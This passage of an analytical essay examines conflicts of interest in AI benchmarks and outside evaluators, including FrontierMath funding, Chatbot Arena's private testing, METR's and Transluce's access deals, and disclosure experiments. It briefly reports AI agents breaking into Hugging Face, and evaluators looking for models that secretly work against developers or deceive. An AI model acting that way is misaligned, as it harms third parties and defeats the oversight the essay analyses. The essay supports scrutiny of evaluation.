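Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Its benchmark pages now carry a notice that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. For Tier 4, Epoch kept 20 problems from OpenAI entirely, withholding the questions as well as the solutions. It also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4 and provided computing credits, and said it had kept full editorial independence. Epoch published a score of 2 per cent for Grok 4 on Tier 4, so the payment evidently didn't buy a flattering result. (Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally counted these as failures.)

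In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same. As with Scale AI's private questions, secrecy made it harder for outsiders to spot the mistakes.

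OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but this matters less now that models can solve nearly all of the hardest tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so the model apparently missed only one. If OpenAI can still see no more than 28 of the 41, Astra must have solved at least 12 that the company had never seen.

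Epoch AI's newer benchmark uses unsolved problems, so Epoch cannot give a sponsor the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent with a budget of $300 per problem. The protection against advance access to answers will weaken as people publish solutions that later models can learn from.

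### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a site launched by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Contrary Research describes the site's appeal as a ranking led by the public. Developers cannot buy the questions in advance because visitors make them up. But the site has let developers test unreleased models privately and publish a score only for the one they release.

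*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. These counts may be slightly off, because the researchers identified private models partly by asking the models who had made them.

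They also submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site's operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In each case, a developer could have published only the higher score.

The paper also found that developers had unequal access to visitors' questions. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared about 30 per cent. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The operators object that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, a developer that sees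 millions of visitors' questions can learn what they tend to ask, even if it can't see future questions in advance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that many of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They had a reason to find that the ranking favoured larger rivals, and the site's operators had a reason to defend it. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the site's rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site could handle. By the operators' count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The response also points out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

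### How much could Meta gain from 27 attempts?

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't settle how large the gain is. The paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators are right that the estimate depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

By the selection formula given earlier, the highest of 27 independent results will be about 2.0*s* above the true score on average, where *s* is the standard deviation of the error. The scores of the two identical copies had 95 per cent margins of about 21 points either way, which implies that *s* is about 11. If Meta had submitted 27 identical models and each had received a similar number of votes, the best would have scored about 22 points too high, which could have raised it several places in the ranking.

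More votes make *s* smaller. The operators calculate a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies that *s* is about 5. With that value, the best of 27 would score about 10 points too high. Most of the disagreement disappears once both sides assume the same number of votes.

Meta's models were presumably not identical, so choosing the best would also have found one that voters really preferred. Suppose the models' true scores varied with a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is again 11. The two sources of variation combine as follows:

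total spread = √(20² + 11²) ≈ 23

The highest of 27 scores would then be about 46 points above the group's average. About 35 of those points would reflect voters' real preferences, and the other 11 would be luck. The operators argue that new votes soon remove the luck and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is a strong reply if the developer releases the model it tested. But in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick climbed to second place in a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one the public could use, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. New votes could not correct this, because visitors were still voting on the unreleased version.

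The operators said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This would help, since most launch publicity comes before those votes are in. But a developer could avoid the label by testing exactly 10 models, which would still give it about three-quarters of the score inflation from testing 27. Singh and colleagues would instead ban developers from withdrawing scores. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complains that the public could have used the unpublished scores to see how well each company was really doing.

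In May 2025, a month after the paper appeared, the operators' new company, LMArena, raised $100 million in a round led by the University of California's investment office and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in OpenAI. LMArena later began selling evaluations to AI developers, so, like Scale AI, it now has customers among the companies it ranks. There is no evidence that this has changed a ranking, but LMArena would have more to lose than a university project if a large developer stopped submitting its models.

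### Do published scores survive a re-test?

If developers regularly exaggerated their scores, an outsider who ran the same test should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this with one leading model from each of eight developers, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
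| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

None of the differences from Epoch's own scores was statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. In the other seven cases, the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of the seven were higher. Given Epoch's margins of error, chance could easily produce a gap that size. Even if the gap is real, it is too small to mislead many customers.

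*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) used a much larger collection of scores and found that developers systematically reported higher scores than outside testers did. The typical gap was only about 0.2 points and did not differ between American and Chinese developers. But SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains the study's methods, says that only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sources. The study also excluded pairs with unusually large gaps to keep data-entry errors from skewing the results, which is sensible but could also hide the worst exaggerations.

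Individual gaps can be much larger. Anthropic claimed 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55 per cent over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems, GPT-5.1 scored 76.3 per cent in OpenAI's test and 68 per cent in Epoch's, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The supporting software seems to explain most of that gap. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer has an incentive to choose settings that suit its own model, and a re-test can't show why it chose them.

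Most scores are never re-tested. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, those results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Large differences in opposite directions can cancel out, so this is consistent with Donahue's tiny average. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation.

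Developers also publish scores for their competitors. In 22 of the same 40 reports, developers copied at least some of these scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its comparison table first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8 per cent on one test, then at 78 per cent about three hours later, and at 83 per cent by the next day. Scores for one of OpenAI's own older models also moved down and back up. OpenAI had told reporters that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal. The changes may well have been honest corrections, but readers would have had very different impressions of Anthropic's model depending on when they saw the table.

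There is therefore very little direct evidence on financial stakes. These studies compare developers with outsiders, but they don't compare benchmarks that a developer funded with benchmarks that it didn't. They suggest that outright exaggeration is uncommon on a few popular tests, where a developer is also most likely to get caught.

### Choosing what to measure

Re-running a benchmark can't reveal a sponsor's influence over what it measures, because the same questions will produce much the same score. A developer can fund only the benchmarks on which it expects to do well, just as a drug company can choose which outcome a trial measures. Even if nobody acts dishonestly, customers can end up with many precise scores for maths and few for how often a model gives bad medical advice.

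FrontierMath suited OpenAI because each problem needs an answer that a computer can check, and o3 was designed for long chains of reasoning about questions of that kind. But Epoch had the idea before OpenAI agreed to fund it, and another investor, Nat Friedman, had funded a pilot. OpenAI may have chosen to support a test that made its models look good, or it may have wanted a hard test to guide its engineers, or both.

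Chatbot Arena measures voters' preferences, which are easy to mistake for general quality. Like paid raters, its voters may favour a friendlier or more confident answer, and they often can't check whether it is correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may have fitted their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. If so, the 35 points of real preference in the example above would reflect only the preferences of people who resemble Arena's voters.

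Researchers could look for this kind of bias by comparing a sponsor's lead over its competitors on a benchmark it funded with its lead on similar benchmarks it didn't fund. FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, provides the first half of such a comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a new record for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem out of 48. With a lead that small, OpenAI can't have gained much from funding the test, unless Google's model was clearly better on similar benchmarks that OpenAI didn't fund.

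## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI companies?

Anyone with enough money can run a benchmark on a model that is on sale, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to find out what its unreleased models can do or whether its safety reports leave something out. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have this permission from at least one frontier AI company, meaning a developer of the most capable models. Their rules on money differ greatly, but all four depend on a developer for access, which may limit their independence more than any payment does.

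### Who pays the evaluators

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other ties and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None from AI companies, and no donations from frontier company employees | Accepts free tokens; discloses conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges a market rate, which never depends on the result | Refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates; recuses staff with a financial interest in them |
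| Transluce | No paid evaluations so far, but 38 per cent of 2025 revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | May accept free computing; recuses staff who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it |
| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR has the strictest funding rule. It bans donations from AI developers' employees and gifts made at their direction, but the ban apparently doesn't cover former employees who still own millions of dollars of a developer's shares. Transluce's 38 per cent figure also leaves out gifts from former employees, because its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave.

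OpenAI employees accounted for only 6 of those 38 percentage points. Transluce has therefore received five times as much from the staff of a major OpenAI competitor as from OpenAI's own staff, and it is hard to say which way this would bias its evaluations of OpenAI. The donations came without restrictions, and the policy requires Transluce to disclose money from a developer's competitors along with its findings.

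Unlike METR, which depends only on donors, Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as inspectors in older industries do. Such a fee at least pays for thorough work, which many of the fees in Gujarat's old system did not. But it also gives Apollo a reason to please the companies it evaluates, because it wants them to renew its contracts.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He treats the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, and it suggests that money isn't the company's only concern. Still, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might make another offer. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, it would also profit from a sale to OpenAI.

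Anthropic pays at least one of its own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed staff, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could easily afford to lose the fee. But it has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025 and planned, as part of that partnership, to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. The people who run the partnership have much more to lose from a harsh report than Accenture as a whole does, just as Arthur Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron far more than their firm did.

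### Government institutes

A government institute can test models without a developer's money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release. Governments also pay for some outside evaluation. AISI helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice.

Governments have their own interests, however. In 2025, Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered both work with AISI and the use of the companies' models in public services. Ministers who want a developer's investment may not welcome a report that embarrasses the company. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The findings may well have been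 right, but the department had an interest in American models doing better.

Public funding doesn't guarantee access either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a problem with the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own red-teaming confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

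### OpenAI's embedded pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with all four evaluators in the table. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire will use its own software to help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but helping a company's engineers is different from telling the public whether the company is being careful.

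*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. METR also takes no payment, but Apollo's general policy suggests that OpenAI is probably paying Apollo.

OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company needs some control over who sees its most valuable secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Its protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How much these help will depend on how long the periods last and whether they cover job discussions during an assessment as well as jobs taken afterwards.

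Transluce's access is narrow. It gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Apollo's team is larger and will stay longer, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

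Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to approach Apollo under that condition, especially so soon after the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR.

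OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it is less convincing because OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier.

The evaluators write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. According to Apollo's account of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This seems a fair compromise, since an employee may be wrong, and readers will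 at least know that something is missing.

The more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the unreleased model deceived people much more often than the released ones, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. Yet the main argument for embedding evaluators was that outsiders had been seeing models too late, after companies had already started using them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but the committee belongs to the foundation of the company under review.

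OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that a hacker could exploit. There is less reason to delay a finding that OpenAI's own tests were too easy, because improving the tests wouldn't make the earlier results more reliable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

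Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, internal data on training, and figures on staffing and computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was more than METR had expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

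Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't surprise them. Their main evidence was that an index combining many benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

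Anthropic's public report in August had been more reassuring. It said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

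Anthropic's and METR's figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared current progress with past progress. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without that extra help, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The old rate already included some help from AI, so the true multiple would be higher. Anthropic's public statement may therefore have been accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company's multiple was well below two.

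The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking how METR reached its views. METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but repeated the company's argument that disclosing the material would help competitors. The argument is believable, but a company with other reasons for hiding the evidence would say the same.

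An earlier METR project needed far fewer redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But the report was about whether AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, and evidence about that is probably less useful to a competitor.

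One METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic, and colleagues could have limited the effect by checking that person's work. However, the project had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff, and they disagreed about the result, so one person's leanings could have strongly influenced it. Taking that evaluator off the project would have been safer.

### Shared funders, friends and colleagues

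Two critics say the problem goes well beyond one evaluator's job talks. Gyges responded in September 2026 to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what a company with thousands of staff is doing. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, which adds to the social ties it discloses.

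Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, provides a large share of charitable funding for AI work. Gyges says its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the research group that METR split off from. METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

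Bak-Coleman finds similar connections across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluation group, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell had set up the companies' inspectors. In a real case from the tobacco industry, the World Health Organization refused in 2017 to work with a foundation for a "smoke-free world" because Philip Morris was paying for it.

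The comparison raises an uncomfortable concern about how the funding looks, but it only partly fits the AI funders. They say they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have supported people who publish alarming findings about it. A funder with shares in Anthropic has a financial reason to want METR to be gentle with the company and a charitable reason to want it to be tough, and nobody knows which is stronger. If the funders trust Anthropic more than its competitors, METR's staff may have picked up that view from people they respect, without anyone mentioning money.

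Gyges's argument about staffing is weaker. A small team can usefully check a few important claims, as the PCAOB's inspectors do when they select some of a firm's audits. The bigger problem is that Anthropic, unlike a firm the PCAOB inspects, can withhold some of the material. Gyges sensibly suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost little compared with the trust METR might gain.

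METR answers its critics mainly in its policies, where it says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Much of the critics' evidence comes from these disclosures, and Gyges praises METR's candour but rejects its claim to independence. The evaluators also make more modest claims about themselves than Amodei did. Transluce writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

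### How access can bind an unpaid evaluator

Even without job talks, shared funders or friends at Anthropic, METR would still need Anthropic to invite it back for further evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models, and METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator that fell out with OpenAI or Anthropic could still buy ordinary access to their released models, but it would lose the internal evidence that makes its reports useful.

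Donors might then give less, so a developer that had never paid the evaluator anything could still cost it a large part of its budget. Staff who joined to study the newest models might also leave, possibly to work for the developer.

The desire for access can also influence evaluators who care nothing about money. An evaluator might honestly believe that her next assessment could prevent a disaster, and that one harsh sentence in this report isn't worth the risk of losing access. She may sometimes be right, but she could use the same reasoning for every report, because there will always be another model, which will probably be more dangerous.

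Transluce's six-week pilot assessment of OpenAI ends in mid-January. The two organizations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a larger assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next assessment. Transluce has promised to publish any refused requests, which gives it some protection, because a developer that cut its access in response to criticism would have to expect readers to hear about it.

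Developers also need evaluators, at least for now. After Amodei's public commitment, Anthropic would look bad if it expelled METR over an unfavourable report. That gives METR some bargaining power, and its terms have improved during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, though METR signed off on the final text. By November, Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's main report but had no control over its conclusions.

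But this power depends on public attention. OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and people were frightened. Expelling an evaluator would make headlines, but few people would notice if a company answered requests more slowly or offered fewer interviews. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, and has held early talks with others. More evaluators should mean more scrutiny, but they also make it easier for a developer to give the next interesting project to another evaluator.

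### Does published disagreement prove independence?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week assessment. METR was evidently not under Anthropic's complete control, since it published such criticism, and Anthropic evidently did not punish it by denying it access.

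Even a biased evaluator will sometimes disagree with a developer, so a published disagreement is much weaker evidence of independence than it would be if biased evaluators never published one. Suppose that a fully independent evaluator would publish a serious disagreement in 50 per cent of its reviews, and one biased towards the developer would do so in 30 per cent. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 63 per cent confident that the evaluator was independent after one published disagreement, and about 74 per cent confident after two. These percentages are invented, and two reviews of the same company are hardly separate tests.

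The subject of a disagreement also affects how much it shows about METR's independence. Anthropic can tolerate METR saying that the company's survey was poor, or that the company was closer to a threshold than its public report implied. METR still agreed that the risk from the July models was low. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would cost the company far more, and METR hasn't yet faced that choice in public. METR's disagreements have also tended towards greater concern about AI, as many of its donors would expect. They are good evidence that METR isn't simply pleasing Anthropic, but little evidence of whether it is free of pressure from those donors.

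Judging these arrangements only by published reviews also leaves out whatever developers kept from publication, including any reviews they vetoed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which covers another section of the report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. To its credit, Anthropic didn't veto or redact any of it, and the METR team made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its conclusions.

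## Does disclosing a conflict of interest protect the evaluation?

METR told readers that Anthropic could have vetoed its review, and left them to decide how much to trust the review. Disclosure like this is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest, and virtually every policy on the subject includes it, according to *The Limits of Transparency* by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah. It costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up money. But experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice more biased, and that readers are bad at correcting for the bias. Other remedies, such as hiding a model's name from the person scoring it, aim to reduce bias in the judgement itself.

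### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known test of disclosure is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then guessed its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

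Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, with a suggestion from an adviser. Some advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Some estimators with these conflicted advisers saw a notice, in large bold type under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. The rest saw no notice.

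| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

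Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the notice moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. They made significantly larger errors and earned less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, and also exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected.

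One complication in the experiment is that most people underestimated the jars' value, so the guesses of estimators who saw the notice were almost exactly right on average, though more scattered. A follow-up with 261 people used local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

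*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosure made advisers more biased in a house-price study, and Sah found the same when she repeated it. Neither study found much effect on the estimates of the people being advised, though these people earned less with disclosure when Sah combined the two sets of results. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it misleads the people they advise.

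### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Advisers in these experiments couldn't refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse it. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure again made the advice less accurate. Advisers overstated the number of filled dots by an average of 92 with disclosure and 29 without it.

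In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted the conflicted payment. When they knew they would have to disclose it, 33 per cent did, and the average bias fell from 62 dots to 8. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent. The pattern was the same in a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers. Letting advisers choose whether to disclose worked about as well as forcing them to.

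An AI evaluator who knows she must publicly disclose any job negotiations may postpone them until the assessment is over. Disclosure should therefore work best when she learns of the requirement before she acquires a financial interest. Disclosure can do less about her dependence on access, because she can't do the work without it.

Professional norms may matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many experiments with encouraging results made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying. In one, an adviser who gave bad advice always had to pay a penalty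 if the investor requested one. Cain was defending earlier work, but the objection is a good one, because an evaluator who calls a developer's safeguards adequate can nearly always say, often truthfully, that she believed it.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Warning people that a number is biased doesn't easily undo its influence. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference.

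People say they trust research less when they know about a conflict of interest. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described economics papers to economists and members of the American public. Revealing a conflict reduced trust by 28 per cent on average. The amount of money mattered little, with a $10,000 consulting fee reducing trust by 37 per cent and a $1 million fee by 44 per cent. Trust fell by 52 per cent if a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12 per cent if it gave up that right. If people read AI evaluations the same way, Anthropic's right to redact METR's report could have reduced trust in METR more than a large fee would.

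Even a sceptical reader can't tell how much to discount a particular report. Suppose half of the evaluators with a certain financial tie inflate a model's score by 10 points and the other half don't inflate it at all. A reader who knows only about the tie could subtract 5 points from every score. This would be right on average, but each adjusted score would still be off by 5 points, and the honest evaluators would be unfairly distrusted. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, call this loss of trust in good advisers the "disclosure penalty".

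Readers sometimes don't act on a disclosure. In a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital wrote to patients before their appointments about their doctors' financial ties to industry. More than half later knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and were no more likely to miss the appointment. Finding another doctor is hard when you are ill, and a government that needs a dangerous model tested quickly may have no other evaluator.

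Disclosure is still worth having because it lets outsiders examine conflicts of interest. Gyges and Bak-Coleman drew much of their criticism of METR from METR's own disclosures, and researchers could study auditors' consulting fees only after companies had to publish them. Disclosure also lets customers choose a different evaluator where one exists. Its effect on the payments themselves is less clear. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that the federal law requiring drug companies to publish their payments to doctors barely changed the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

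The people who review disclosures should have no conflicts of interest themselves. Bruton and Sacco found in an experiment that reviewers' own interests, or their institutions' interests, tended to influence how they assessed others' conflicts. A developer that screens its evaluators for conflicts, as OpenAI can, may therefore worry more about an evaluator's ties to a competitor than about ties to the developer itself.

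### Hiding the name of the model or the payer

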